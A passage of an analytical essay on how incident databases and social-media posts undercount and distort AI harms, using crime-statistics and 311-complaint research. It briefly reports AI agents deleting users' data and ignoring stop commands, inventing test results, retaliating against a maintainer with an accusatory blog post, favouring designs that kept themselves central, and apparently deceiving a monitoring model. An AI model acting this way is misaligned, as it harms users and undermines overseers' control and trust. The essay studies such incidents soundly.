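Allmendinger and colleagues used the combined incidents to study corporate disclosure. American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks. The researchers checked 18,229 filings by 328 companies to see whether the companies had warned of the kind of harm that later occurred. They could do this for the 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed reports both before and after the event.

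In half of these incidents, neither the filing in force at the time nor the next one mentioned that kind of risk. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false chatbot answers, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the incidents, so the overall figure mostly reflects those five companies. It also leaves out firms that don't file with the American regulator, such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

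The researchers reported the share of each company's incidents that it had warned about, and did not rank companies by safety using raw counts. This avoids part of the problem with firms A and B. If every Alphabet incident were three times as likely to enter the databases as every Microsoft incident, Alphabet's count would be too high relative to Microsoft's, but the share each company had warned about would not change.

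A share can still mislead if the databases are more likely to include a company's incidents for some kinds of harm than for others. Tesla had already disclosed the relevant risk for 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% for Meta. Tesla's filings warn about accidents involving driver assistance, and journalists cover those accidents closely. A hypothetical carmaker has warned investors about crashes but not about biased hiring software, and each causes 100 incidents. If the databases record 50 of the crashes and five of the hiring cases, the company appears to have disclosed the risk for 91% of its incidents, when the true figure is 50%.

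The study's main finding is more reliable than its comparison of companies. Among the 13 companies with both system failures and harms to society, the share disclosed in advance differed by 52 percentage points between the two kinds, close to the 61 points across all incidents. Because the gap also appears within companies, greater press attention to a few of them can't easily explain it. But journalists could still favour the incidents that companies are most likely to have warned about.

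The filings can't serve as a register of AI incidents. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

### How recording errors affect regressions

Researchers often want to explain differences between places or companies as well as rank them. They use regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another, such as burglary with unemployment. *The Impact of Measurement Error in Regression Models* (Pina-Sánchez, Buil-Gil and colleagues, 2023) examines how using police crime figures affects regression results.

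They first compared police records of property crime in 42 English and Welsh police forces with estimates from the national victim survey. On average, the police figure was 34.7% of the survey estimate, and the standard deviation between forces was 7.4 percentage points. The number of missing crimes grew with the amount of crime, which suggests a simple relation:

**recorded crime = true crime × recording rate**

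When crime is the outcome to be explained, under-recording makes every effect look too small. If a rise in unemployment adds ten burglaries per 1,000 homes and the police record 40% of burglaries everywhere, the regression will find an increase of only four. Taking logarithms solves this problem because it turns the multiplication into an addition:

**log(recorded crime) = log(true crime) + log(recording rate)**

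A constant recording rate then shifts all the figures by the same amount and leaves the estimated effects unchanged. If burglaries double from 10 to 20, for example, recorded burglaries also double, from 4 to 8.

When a study uses crime to explain something else, such as people's fears, under-recording has the opposite effect. If ten extra crimes raise fear by one point but the police record only four of them, each recorded crime appears to have 2.5 times its true effect. Random differences in recording between areas pull the estimate back down. In simulations by Pina-Sánchez and colleagues, the effect of crime could look up to twice its true size when the police recorded about 40% of crimes. When they used logarithms, it typically looked about 20% too small.

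The error also biases estimates for other variables. The study's model of worry about crime included people's perceptions of local disorder, which came from the survey and contained no simulated error. Under-recording of crime still inflated the estimated effect of disorder by at least 10%, because crime and disorder are correlated and the model attributed some of crime's effect to disorder.

They recommend a *sensitivity analysis*, which means repeating a calculation under different assumptions to see how much the answer changes. To do this, they treated the survey's crime rates as true, added artificial recording errors and fitted the regression again. They tested scenarios in which up to 80% of crimes went unrecorded, with three levels of variation between areas, and averaged each combination over 10,000 runs. Researchers can use the same method to report a range of plausible effects instead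 of a single figure.

The simulations assume that recording errors are unrelated to the other variables in the model, which Pina-Sánchez and colleagues call a strong simplification. This assumption would be a poor one for AI companies, because a company's size probably affects both how much harm it does and how much press it gets.

If a large firm has 100 times as many users as a small one and the same rate of harm per user, it causes 100 times as many incidents. If its fame also makes each incident ten times as likely to enter the database, it has 1,000 times as many entries. In a regression with logarithms, large firms would then appear to do ten times as much harm per user. A sensitivity analysis for AI incidents would therefore need to vary both the average probability of inclusion and how steeply that probability rises with company size.

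### Patrols that confirm earlier records

Biased records can also influence which events people look for next. This was a central concern about predictive policing, in which software used past crime records to suggest where to patrol. Los Angeles was an early user of PredPol, one of the best-known systems, and dropped it in 2020.

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crimes in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers mainly to poor and largely Black neighbourhoods, where the police had already recorded many drug offences. Estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. Officers sent to those neighbourhoods would find more drug offences, and the new records would seem to confirm the forecast.

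Danielle Ensign and colleagues analysed this loop mathematically in 2018. In a simplified version, two districts have equal crime, but past records show 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other. Each day, one patrol goes to a district chosen at random, with odds proportional to its recorded crimes, and finds one crime. On average, the first district gains 60% of the new records, so the false difference persists. If one district has even slightly more crime for patrols to find, that district's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%.

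Ensign and colleagues showed that the software could avoid this by giving less weight to crimes found where it was more likely to send a patrol, a method similar to inverse-probability weighting. They also found that adding crimes reported by victims weakened the loop but did not remove it.

Victims' reports are biased even without a feedback loop. In 2021, Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova simulated crime in Bogotá using survey data on victimization and reporting in each district. Their forecasting model, which used only crimes reported by victims, shifted predicted hot spots away from districts with high crime and low reporting and toward districts where victims reported more.

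The best-known contrary evidence comes from a randomized trial in Los Angeles. Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, and two colleagues reported in 2018 that the ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers followed the software and days when they followed maps made by human analysts. The trial was a field experiment, while the Oakland, Bogotá and two-district results come from simulations or mathematics. But the analysts also relied on police records, so the trial could not detect a bias that both methods shared. In addition, the software predicted burglary and car crime, which victims often report themselves, so a feedback loop was less likely than with drug offences.

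### Does press attention create a similar loop?

An AI incident database could develop a feedback loop if people search for new incidents where they found the old ones. For example, keyword alerts for the names of well-known companies would turn up more incidents involving those companies.

Say a database has 50 entries for firm A and 20 for firm B after its first year. If contributors divided 100 hours of searching between the firms in that proportion the next year, and found one new incident an hour, they would add about 71 for A and 29 for B. The ratio would stay at about 2.5 even if the two firms did equal harm, and the second year's data would seem to confirm the first year's ranking.

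Newsrooms may reinforce the loop. After a widely reported death linked to a chatbot, editors may assign more reporters to the company behind it, and other users may recognize their own experiences and contact the press. But journalists also lose interest in familiar failures, as they seem to have done with robot accidents, which weakens the loop. AIM should have a weaker loop than AIID because its software scans a general stream of news and its searches don't depend on earlier entries, but its data would still reflect any loop within the press.

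No one seems to have measured the effect, but researchers could do so using the compulsory American crash reports. After one company's crash attracts national coverage, they could check whether a larger share of its later crashes enters AIID than before, and compare the change with that for its rivals. The crashes compared would need to be of similar severity. If the share rose only for the company in the news, that would be good evidence that press attention distorts the later record.

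### Bounds and E-values

When nobody can measure the inclusion probability, analysts can calculate how much the missing data could change a result. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes two such methods for studying whether more automated AI systems do more harm. It describes both in one paragraph and doesn't apply them to any incidents.

The first comes from the economist Charles Manski. The analyst considers the most extreme possibilities for the missing cases instead of assuming that they resemble the recorded ones. Suppose that 200 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use in Allmendinger and colleagues' data name a certain company. Its share is 5% if it was involved in none of the 1,706 incidents without a named organization, and 50% if it was involved in all of them. The company's true share of the recorded incidents must lie within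 these *bounds*, provided the 200 attributions are correct and the company wasn't left out of any incident that names another organization.

Bounds become much wider when they have to cover unreported incidents too. If a share *q* of recorded incidents involves highly automated systems and a fraction *ρ* of all incidents is unreported, the true share lies between:

**(1 − *ρ*) × *q*  and  (1 − *ρ*) × *q* + *ρ***

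If *q* is 60% and half of all incidents are unreported, the true share is between 30% and 80%. If 99% are unreported, the true share is between 0.6% and 99.6%, so the analyst learns almost nothing about it. The unreported fraction is probably at least 99% for many kinds of AI harm.

The second method is the E-value, which the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. It applies to a risk ratio (*RR*), meaning the risk in one group divided by the risk in another:

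**E-value = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))**

For firms A and B, the ratio of 2.5 gives an E-value of about 4.4. A hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it were 4.4 times as common at A as at B and also multiplied the risk by 4.4. If either of these numbers were smaller, the other would have to be larger.

However, the E-value was designed for hidden causes, and it can make a ranking based on incident counts look more secure than it is. If the database is 2.5 times as likely to record A's incidents as B's, that alone explains the difference. An analyst who reported only the E-value of 4.4 might lead readers to think that explaining the difference would take a much larger bias.

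Bounds on the relative inclusion probability are more useful for comparing companies. If the evidence shows only that B's inclusion probability is between 20% and 100% of A's, B does between 0.4 and 2 times as much harm as A, before allowing for chance, so either firm could be worse. If a comparison with crash reports raised the lower limit to 50%, B would do between 0.4 and 0.8 times as much harm as A, so A would be the more harmful firm.

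## Reports volunteered by the public: city complaint lines and posts on X

To narrow bounds like these, researchers need to know how readily different people report the same kind of problem. Urban researchers have studied this through city complaint lines. Residents of many North American cities can call 311 or use an app to report graffiti, potholes and other non-emergency problems. Boston's line receives more than 500 reports a day, according to the Social Science Research Council's *How to Navigate the Data Deluge*.

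Complaints to city lines resemble the posts that the Observatory collects from X, because in both cases someone who saw a problem chose to report it without waiting for a journalist. They also share a weakness, since a street may have many complaints because it has many problems or only because many people there complain.

### Separating problems from complaints

In *Ecometrics in the Age of Big Data*, O'Brien, Sampson and Winship (2015) used more than 300,000 requests to the city of Boston from 2011 and 2012 to measure "broken windows", the criminologists' name for visible signs of neglect such as graffiti and litter. Before comparing neighbourhoods, they had to measure how willing residents were to look after public space, which they called *custodianship*.

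For this, they needed problems they could find without waiting for a complaint. They identified 244 street light outages across the city, and the public works department assessed the condition of every sidewalk. If residents report most of the broken lights in one neighbourhood but few in another, the number of broken lights can't explain the difference.

Checking street lights across a city is slow, so the researchers also looked for signs of custodianship in the complaint records. They counted registered users who had reported public problems, and those who had reported more than two in a year. They then adjusted for custodianship in each neighbourhood's counts of housing problems, illegal occupancy and other signs of neglect. O'Brien and Sampson (2015), in *Public and Private Spheres of Neighborhood Disorder*, went on to study how disorder leads to violence.

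In a simplified example, the adjustment changes which of two neighbourhoods appears to have more graffiti. Residents of the first report 60% of broken lights and make 60 complaints about graffiti. Residents of the second report 20% of broken lights and make 30 complaints about graffiti. Dividing the complaints by the share of lights reported gives estimates of 100 cases of graffiti in the first neighbourhood and 150 in the second.

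The adjustment assumes that people who report broken lights are about as likely to report other problems. That is reasonable for graffiti on the same street, but less so for bedbugs, which only the tenant sees and may be embarrassed to mention.

An AI company could run a similar test. If it found in its logs that a coding agent had deleted files against instructions in 1,000 American and 1,000 Brazilian sessions, researchers could count the posts on X about those sessions. Twenty American posts and four Brazilian ones would mean American users were five times as likely to post. Researchers could use that ratio to compare other coding failures in the two countries, but they could not assume it held for conversations about self-harm, which few users would want to publish.

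### Inferring reporting rates from duplicate reports

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses duplicate reports to estimate reporting rates without street inspections. The first report of a fallen tree shows that the tree is there, and later reports from other people show how quickly residents report such a tree once it has fallen.

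They assume that reports about an existing problem arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate. This is a *Poisson process*. If the rate is 0.5 reports a day, the first report comes after two days on average. The simplest estimate of the rate adds up the figures for all problems of one kind:

**reporting rate = further reports ÷ days observed after the first report**

For example, if 100 fallen trees received 50 further reports over a combined 1,000 days, the rate is 0.05 a day and the average delay before the first report is 20 days. The first report doesn't count, because every problem in the records has one. The observation period can't end just before the second report, because the count would then always be zero. Liu and colleagues ended it when the city inspected the problem or started work on it, or after 100 days, whichever came first.

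They applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between June 2017 and June 2020. The city had marked duplicates only among the requests it inspected, which left 81,638 separate problems to analyse after data cleaning. A regression model then estimated how the reporting rate varied with the type of problem, the condition of the tree and the location. The table shows the average delay before the first report for a tree of average size:

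| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or sidewalk problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

People in downtown Manhattan reported problems about three times as fast as people in Queens. Reporting was also faster in areas that were more densely populated, richer or whiter, or had more college graduates. An analysis of 949,352 requests in Chicago again showed that residents reported urgent problems, such as open fire hydrants, sooner and that reporting rates differed between neighbourhoods.

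The raw number of reports per problem would have been a misleading measure of how quickly people report. Problems in Manhattan received an average of 1.12 reports and those in Brooklyn 1.67, although people in Manhattan reported more than twice as fast, according to the model. Inspectors reached Manhattan's problems after a median of 2.25 days, compared with 8.68 in Brooklyn, which left less time for duplicate reports.

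The researchers tested their estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York around noon on 4 August 2020. The parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. Because most of the damage happened at about the same time, the researchers knew roughly how long each report had taken. When they sorted the problems into 30 groups by predicted delay, the correlation between the groups' average predicted and actual delays was 0.88, but for individual problems it was only 0.20. The method therefore works well for comparing neighbourhoods, but not for estimating how long a particular fallen tree went unreported.

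### Who takes part

Studies of other reporting services disagree about how unequal participation is. FixMyStreet is a website where people report potholes and similar defects to the authorities. KU Leuven's *The Socio-Demographic Inequality of Crowdsourced Civic Participation* covers 30,041 reports from Brussels and describes significant differences in use between the city's districts. Matthews and colleagues (2022), who analysed FixMyStreet reports from across the UK, point out that treating such reports as an accurate picture of local problems assumes everyone is equally able and willing to report.

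Clark and Brudney (2019), in *Citizen Representation in City Government-Driven Crowdsourcing*, found a more even pattern in San Francisco, where surveys of residents in 2011, 2013 and 2015 showed no systematic bias in participation across a range of socio-economic measures. This doesn't necessarily contradict the New York results, because the surveys measured who takes part, while Liu and colleagues measured how soon anyone reports a given problem. Two districts could have the same share of 311 users and still differ in how quickly someone reports a dangerous branch.

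Clark and Brudney also suggest that people report more when the city responds. Something similar may happen on X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention an incident involving the coding platform Replit that users first reported on X. It attracted enough attention to force a change to the company's AI agent. Users who see a company fix a problem after a public complaint have a reason to post about the next one, so a responsive company could accumulate more reports than one that ignores complaints.

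Solymosi, Bowers and Fujiyama (2018), in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Perceptions of Neighbourhood Disorder*, argue that the bias in such reports is informative because it reflects how people experience their surroundings. A graffiti report shows that the graffiti bothered someone, which a count of all the graffiti in the city would not show. Likewise, many posts about one kind of AI failure show that it disturbs users, even if other kinds are more common.

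### How the Observatory scores posts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues used more than 1,000 keywords to find 3.4 million posts, of which 183,420 passed the first screen. Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, then scored each of these from 0 to 9.

The researchers told the model to score a post 0 if it contained no transcript, meaning a screenshot of an exchange with an AI system or a link to one. Jokes, advertisements, complaints about political bias and cases where the user had tricked the AI into misbehaving were also to score low. A 3 meant that an ordinary error would explain the behaviour at least as well. A 5 meant that the transcript clearly seemed to show an AI system acting against someone's intentions or concealing what it did, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the source was somewhat doubtful. A 7 required evidence that would concern a sceptical expert.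 When unsure, the model was to choose the lower score.

The threshold of 5 was met by 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. In the incident that scored 8, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

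Two experts independently scored 52 posts so that the researchers could choose a language model and test its scores. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalizes large differences more than small ones. The kappa between the two experts was 0.70. The researchers then averaged the experts' scores, after a discussion of any that differed by more than two points, and compared nine language models' scores with these averages. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest, with a kappa of 0.77.

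The model performed about as well as another expert would have. Averaging two experts' scores removes some of their individual error, which makes the average easier to agree with than either expert alone. By a standard formula for correlations, which should hold roughly for this kappa, a third expert as reliable as the first two would reach about 0.76 against that average.

The test provides little evidence about false alarms. The researchers picked the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they had identified, but only about one in 200 of the posts that passed the first screen scored 5 or more. If Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly scored just 0.2% of the irrelevant posts that high, about 365 of the 895 posts that met the threshold would be false alarms. A test on 52 posts could not detect an error rate that low. Experts could estimate the share of false alarms directly by reviewing a random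 sample of the 895.

They could also sample the 3.2 million posts that the first screen removed. If one in 10,000 of those contained credible evidence, the Observatory missed about 320 posts, more than a third of the number it kept.

### Removing duplicate posts

Software first sorted the 895 posts into 809 groups with similarly worded summaries. It then merged groups whose posts named the same product and type of action, such as Claude deleting data, if the posts were within 60 days of each other and their wording was at least slightly similar. This left 690 groups.

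The second step sometimes merged posts about different incidents. It joined six posts into one incident through a chain of matches between pairs, although each post described a separate occasion on which Claude had deleted someone's data. A review of all groups with three or more posts separated them. The paper calls this review manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for it, so a person may not have checked every group.

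The review also split five posts about Replit into five incidents, which seems to be a mistake. According to the paper's descriptions, two of the posts concern the same deleted database, two concern the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of failures by several products. Splitting them makes the count too high. However, nobody reviewed groups of two posts, and some of those may combine separate incidents, which would make the count lower than it should be for those groups.

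### Comparing the Observatory with AIID

Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that AIID captured only a small fraction of the 698 incidents, but they don't give a number. More recent figures make this plausible. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that AIID added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July 2026. The Observatory recorded more than twice as many in July alone. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) puts the Observatory's total for the year at more than 1,600 by late August.

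Part of the gap comes from AIID's definition of an incident. If an agent invents a test result and the user notices at once, the Observatory may count the case, but AIID's editors would probably find neither harm nor a credible near miss. Two people could separate missed incidents from ineligible ones by applying AIID's five questions to a random sample of 100 Observatory incidents. If 30 qualified and AIID held three of those, its inclusion probability for eligible incidents of this kind would be about 10%, compared with 3% for the full sample.

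Checking which AIID incidents are missing from the Observatory would matter just as much. The Observatory covers a narrower range of failures, so it leaves out most of what AIID contains, including deepfake fraud and wrongful arrests after a face-recognition match. Even within its own subject, it could miss a case that a newspaper covered but nobody posted with a screenshot.

### Applying the duplicate method to the Observatory

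The duplicates in the Observatory's data might be used to estimate how many incidents nobody posted about. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shaffer Shane and colleagues did this, and the calculation here is only an illustration. It uses the number of posts per incident instead of the timing of the posts.

If posts about incidents follow a Poisson process and each incident receives *m* posts on average, a share *e*⁻ᵐ of incidents receives none. The average among incidents with at least one post is then:

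**posts per observed incident = *m* ÷ (1 − *e*⁻ᵐ)**

For the Observatory this average is 895 ÷ 698, or 1.28, which makes *m* about 0.52. About 59% of incidents would then receive no posts, and the total number of incidents would be about 1,720.

The result depends heavily on a few cases. In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to a user, Summer Yue, and ignored repeated commands to stop. That incident accounts for 112 of the 895 posts. The table shows how the total changes without it, and without all eight incidents that the paper lists as confirmed viral cases:

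| Incidents included | Posts | Incidents | *m* | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 895 | 698 | 0.52 | 1,720 |
| Without the deleted emails | 783 | 697 | 0.24 | 3,300 |
| Without the eight viral incidents | 740 | 690 | 0.14 | 5,200 |

Leaving out one incident nearly doubles the total, because the 112 posts were not independent. Most people who posted about the emails had presumably read about them on X, whereas New Yorkers who report the same fallen tree have usually seen it themselves. With *m* at 0.52, a Poisson process would be expected to produce less than one incident with five or more posts, but the Observatory has at least six.

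Leaving out the viral cases doesn't make the method valid, because most of the other incidents happened in a private chat or on one person's computer. Only that person could report them first-hand, so the lack of a second report isn't evidence of how willing people are to post. If 500 of the 698 incidents had a single witness each, they could be 5% of 10,000 such incidents or 0.5% of 100,000, and the posts would look the same.

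Liu and colleagues warn that their method doesn't easily handle private incidents such as bedbugs or food poisoning. Even for tree problems in New York, their model treats about two-thirds as ones that could only receive a single report, perhaps because the person reporting was asking for a personal service such as pruning.

Users also differ in how willing they are to post. Suppose keen users witness 1,000 incidents and post about each an average of once, while reluctant users witness another 1,000 and post an average of 0.1 times. About 727 incidents will then appear in 1,100 posts. The formula gives a total of about 1,230 instead of 2,000, because it treats the keen users' habits as typical. False alarms raise the estimate instead. An invented incident that nobody else mentions looks like a genuine one with a single post, and the formula treats many single posts as a sign that many more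 incidents went unreported.

The method could work for AI failures that several strangers can see. When a driverless taxi blocks a junction, each neighbour who calls 311 makes a separate report, and the city knows when the car moved away. Liu and colleagues also suggest using their method for software bugs that users report in public code repositories. Each bug would count as one incident, and everyone affected would be a possible witness. The observation period would end when the developers fixed the bug. Analysts would have to exclude people who reported the bug only after reading someone else's post.

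### What X adds and leaves out

Posts on X can reveal minor technical failures that no newspaper would cover. Most of the harm from the Observatory's incidents was limited or easy to reverse, such as deleted code that the user could restore from a backup. The posts also don't depend on whether one busy editor happens to read about a case.

But journalism still affects what people post. The Observatory's incidents include a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service and a lawsuit, reported by Reuters, that links a chatbot to a murder-suicide. Reporters also look for stories on X, which is one reason an estimate of the number of incidents based on the overlap between the Observatory and a news-based database would probably be too low.

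Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe several biases in their method. Technology professionals and AI enthusiasts are over-represented on X, so the collection probably contains too many failures of coding agents and too few from hospitals, schools or government offices. Confidentiality rules prevent many developers from posting transcripts from work. Less technical users may not recognize that anything unusual has happened, and those who do are more likely to post if the behaviour was dramatic. The published search terms are in English, so the Observatory, like AIID, is weak in other languages.

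Some of the search terms describe the user's reaction, such as "scary", "terrifying" and "WTF", so the search is more likely to find posts from frightened users than from bored ones. It may miss a post from a user who calmly writes "it did that thing again" about the fifth deleted file. Familiar failures could therefore appear less often in the data even if they happen as often as before, much as news coverage of robot accidents declined.

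Posts on X also leave out successful deception, because users can report an agent's lie only after discovering it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear cases in which a model's written reasoning differed from the process that produced its answer, and they suggest that such cases may be too subtle for users to notice.

Description bias can be worse here than in the news, because nobody checks the user's description before publication. In several incidents, the main evidence of a motive is the AI's own admission when the user confronted it. One system had recommended a software design that kept it in a central role, and later attributed this to a "control bias". Chatbots tend to agree with users who accuse them, so such an admission is weak evidence of why the system behaved as it did.

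Other databases can introduce further errors when they summarize the Observatory's findings. In the OECD's entry on the July incidents, the software-written explanation lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms. But The News International, describing the same findings, reported that most of the incidents had not caused significant harm.

Fabricated screenshots are a less frequent problem for news-based databases, because a reporter may ask to see the original conversation. Anyone can edit the text on a web page and screenshot it, and a shocking exchange with a chatbot can attract a large audience. Claude Opus 4.6 gave lower scores to posts that looked implausible or promotional, but this mainly catches careless forgeries. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they could not verify one of their most striking examples, a screenshot that seems to show Claude trying to deceive a second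 model assigned to summarize its reasoning.

Links to a conversation on the AI company's own website are better evidence than screenshots, because users can't edit the transcript. They can still mislead if the user told the chatbot earlier to play a role. Links are also less useful for coding agents, which often run outside a chat window, so the only record is a screenshot or a log on the user's computer.

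The Observatory could estimate the share of fabricated incidents by choosing 100 incidents at random and asking the people who posted them for logs or a link. If 15 turned out to be false, about 105 of the 698 incidents would probably be false, with a 95% interval from about 65 to 165. Some people wouldn't reply, and forgers would have the most reason not to, so the Observatory would need to report the unanswered cases separately. If 70 people replied and 10 of their posts were false, between 10% and 40% of the sample would be false.

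## Whether a rising count means rising harm

False entries distort a trend less than they distort a total. If 15% of the Observatory's incidents were false in every month, each monthly count would be too high, but the percentage growth from month to month would be correct. The same is true of missing incidents, so even a very incomplete database can show whether harm is growing if it misses the same share every month.

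### What cancels when comparing two years

The expected number of entries is exposure times harm per exposure times inclusion probability. Dividing one year's entries by an earlier year's gives:

**growth in entries = growth in exposure × growth in harm per exposure × growth in inclusion probability**

Each growth figure is the later value divided by the earlier one. If the inclusion probability stays the same, its growth figure is 1 and it drops out of the calculation, even if its value is unknown.

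Suppose AI systems cause 2,000 incidents one year and 3,000 the next. A database that records 1% of them each year has 20 entries and then 30, which correctly shows a 50% increase. If its coverage doubles to 2% in the second year, it has 60 entries that year, and harm seems to have tripled. If its coverage instead falls to 0.5%, it has 15, and harm seems to have fallen by a quarter.

Better coverage can't raise the count much in a database that is already nearly complete. The Gun Violence Archive held about 81% of the shootings in police data from four cities, so including the rest would raise its count by only about 23%. For harmful chatbot conversations, the estimated probability of inclusion is three in a million. That probability could grow tenfold, raising the count tenfold with no increase in harm, and the database would still miss almost all of these conversations.

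### When American crime trends disagreed

American crime statistics provide a test of whether coverage stays constant, because the national victim survey measures crime independently of the police. Remrey and Tinney compare the two sources for 2015 to 2024. They leave simple assault out of the survey figures to bring them closer to the police definition of violent crime, which also includes homicide. The sources diverged most sharply between 2021 and 2022:

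| Violent crimes per 1,000 people | 2021 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, all crimes | 5.6 | 9.8 | +75% |
| Survey, crimes reported to police | 2.9 | 4.7 | +62% |
| Police figures | 3.8 | 4.0 | +5% |

*When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025) reports that the FBI originally announced a 2% fall, then revised its figures in 2024 without explaining why. The conflict became an issue in that year's presidential election.

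If the survey rates were exactly right, a violent crime in 2022 was only about 60% as likely to appear in the police figures as one in 2021. Victims calling the police less often explains little of this drop, because the share of crimes they said they had reported fell only from 52% to 48%.

Lauritsen and Lopez think much of the gap comes from differences in method. The survey counts a crime in the year of the interview, and interviewers ask about the previous six months, so the 2022 figures included many crimes from late 2021. When they sorted crimes by the date they happened and used the whole population as the base, the 2021 rate rose from 4.7 to 6.1 per 1,000. Violence had therefore begun to rise earlier than the published survey rates suggested.

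The police figures had problems too. In 2021 the FBI stopped accepting data in its older format, and the share of the population covered by usable police data fell from about 95% to 65%. Police may also record fewer crimes when they are short of staff. Lauritsen and Lopez cite an analysis that attributed part of the rise in police-recorded violence from 1973 to 1992 to greater police productivity, but they say nobody has checked whether lower productivity had the opposite effect recently. The survey also leaves out children under 12, homeless people and people in institutions, and its estimates vary by chance.

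Survey and police data both show large falls in violence, burglary and car theft over the three decades from 1993. But the two can disagree even over long periods. In Remrey and Tinney's figures, the survey rate of violent crime rose by 31% from 2015 to 2024, while the police rate fell slightly. The size of that rise depends on the starting year, because the survey rate was 8.6 in 2018, almost the same as the 8.9 in 2024.

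Property crime shows how a change in reporting can exaggerate a real trend. The rate recorded by police fell by 28% from 2015 to 2024, but the rate estimated from the survey fell by only 12%. Victims reported 35% of these crimes to the police in 2015 and 31% in 2024, so part of the decline in police figures came from less reporting. The comparison is approximate, since the survey counts crimes per household and excludes businesses.

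Homicide trends are easier to trust because both national sources include nearly every ordinary homicide, so their coverage can't change much from year to year. *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025) finds that the homicide rate fell from 2023 to 2024 in both sources, one of which relies on death certificates. AI incident databases have no victim survey to reveal when their coverage changes.

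### Growth figures that start in 2022

The most widely quoted growth figures for AI incidents come from AIID. Booth (2026) reported in the *TIME* article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, to 2.25 times the 2022 level. But 2022 is a poor starting point. Chen and colleagues found that AIID took in fewer reports that year and attributed the dip to limited data collection, not to a decline in incidents.

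They did not estimate how much was missing. The table shows how the answer would change the growth in incidents, assuming that press coverage and everything else about the database stayed the same:

| Coverage in 2022 as a share of coverage in 2024 | Actual growth over two years | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.25 times | 50% |
| 67% | 1.5 times | 22% |
| 50% | 1.13 times | 6% |
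| 44% | none | 0% |

AIID's editors may have since filled some of the gap. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which charts the AIID series, warns that the counts for past years keep changing. Anyone with the current data could repeat the calculation from 2021 or 2023 and see whether the growth rate holds.

Booth also reports that malicious uses, such as scams and disinformation, rose eightfold from 2022. If AIID recorded only half as many of these in 2022 as it would have with later methods, the true rise was fourfold. The finding that malicious use grew faster than other incidents is more reliable, because a 2022 shortfall that affected all kinds of incident equally would cancel out when their growth rates are compared.

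A more recent comparison in the same article avoids the problem. By October 2025, AIID listed more incidents for 2025 than for all of 2024, so the monthly rate had risen by at least 20%. The rise could still reflect more press coverage or more work by editors. AIID editor Daniel Atherton told Booth that greater media scrutiny of AI accounts for part of the increase.

Delays in adding incidents make the latest counts too low. Suppose AIID eventually records 100 incidents from every year, adding 60 in the same year, 25 the next year and 15 the year after. At the end of 2025 it would hold 100 incidents from 2023, 85 from 2024 and 60 from 2025, so a steady rate would look like a 40% decline from 2023 to 2025. Analysts can avoid this by using saved copies of the database to compare each year's count as it stood at the end of that year.

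Counting incidents by the date editors add them removes the delay but measures how many incidents editors processed. Atherton counts 109 new incident numbers from February to April 2026 and 148 in the following three months, a 36% increase. Some of the new entries describe much older events.

### Follow-up stories in AIM

AIM collects articles automatically, so its count doesn't depend on how much time editors have. But it has a four-day limit on adding articles to an event, so later coverage of the same event can be counted as a new one and raise the total. The OECD's software compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones, which should catch some of these repeats.

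Repeat entries can raise the yearly count even when the number of new incidents stays the same, because old incidents keep producing entries. Suppose 100 new incidents happen every year, and each produces another entry the next year, when a lawsuit begins, and one more the year after, when it ends. A monitor that started with no earlier incidents to track would log 100 entries in its first year, 200 in its second and 300 in its third.

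Something like this seems to have happened with chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 American entries in AIM for 2025, covering three individual cases, and eight entries for 2024, covering one. The average number of entries per case therefore rose from eight to about 26. Many of the 2025 entries concerned lawsuits.

A change of method also interrupts AIM's series. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older machine-learning classifier with language models, and it has been relabelling earlier entries so that the two periods match. If the relabelling covers only entries the old classifier accepted, incidents that classifier wrongly rejected will still be missing from the earlier years. The OECD could check how the change affects the count by running both methods on the same few months of news, as the Bureau of Justice Statistics did with its old and new questionnaires.

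### More press attention or less novelty

Growing interest in AI should make an incident more likely to enter a database, while boredom with familiar failures should make it less likely. Incident counts will overstate the growth in harm if the first effect is stronger and understate it if the second is.

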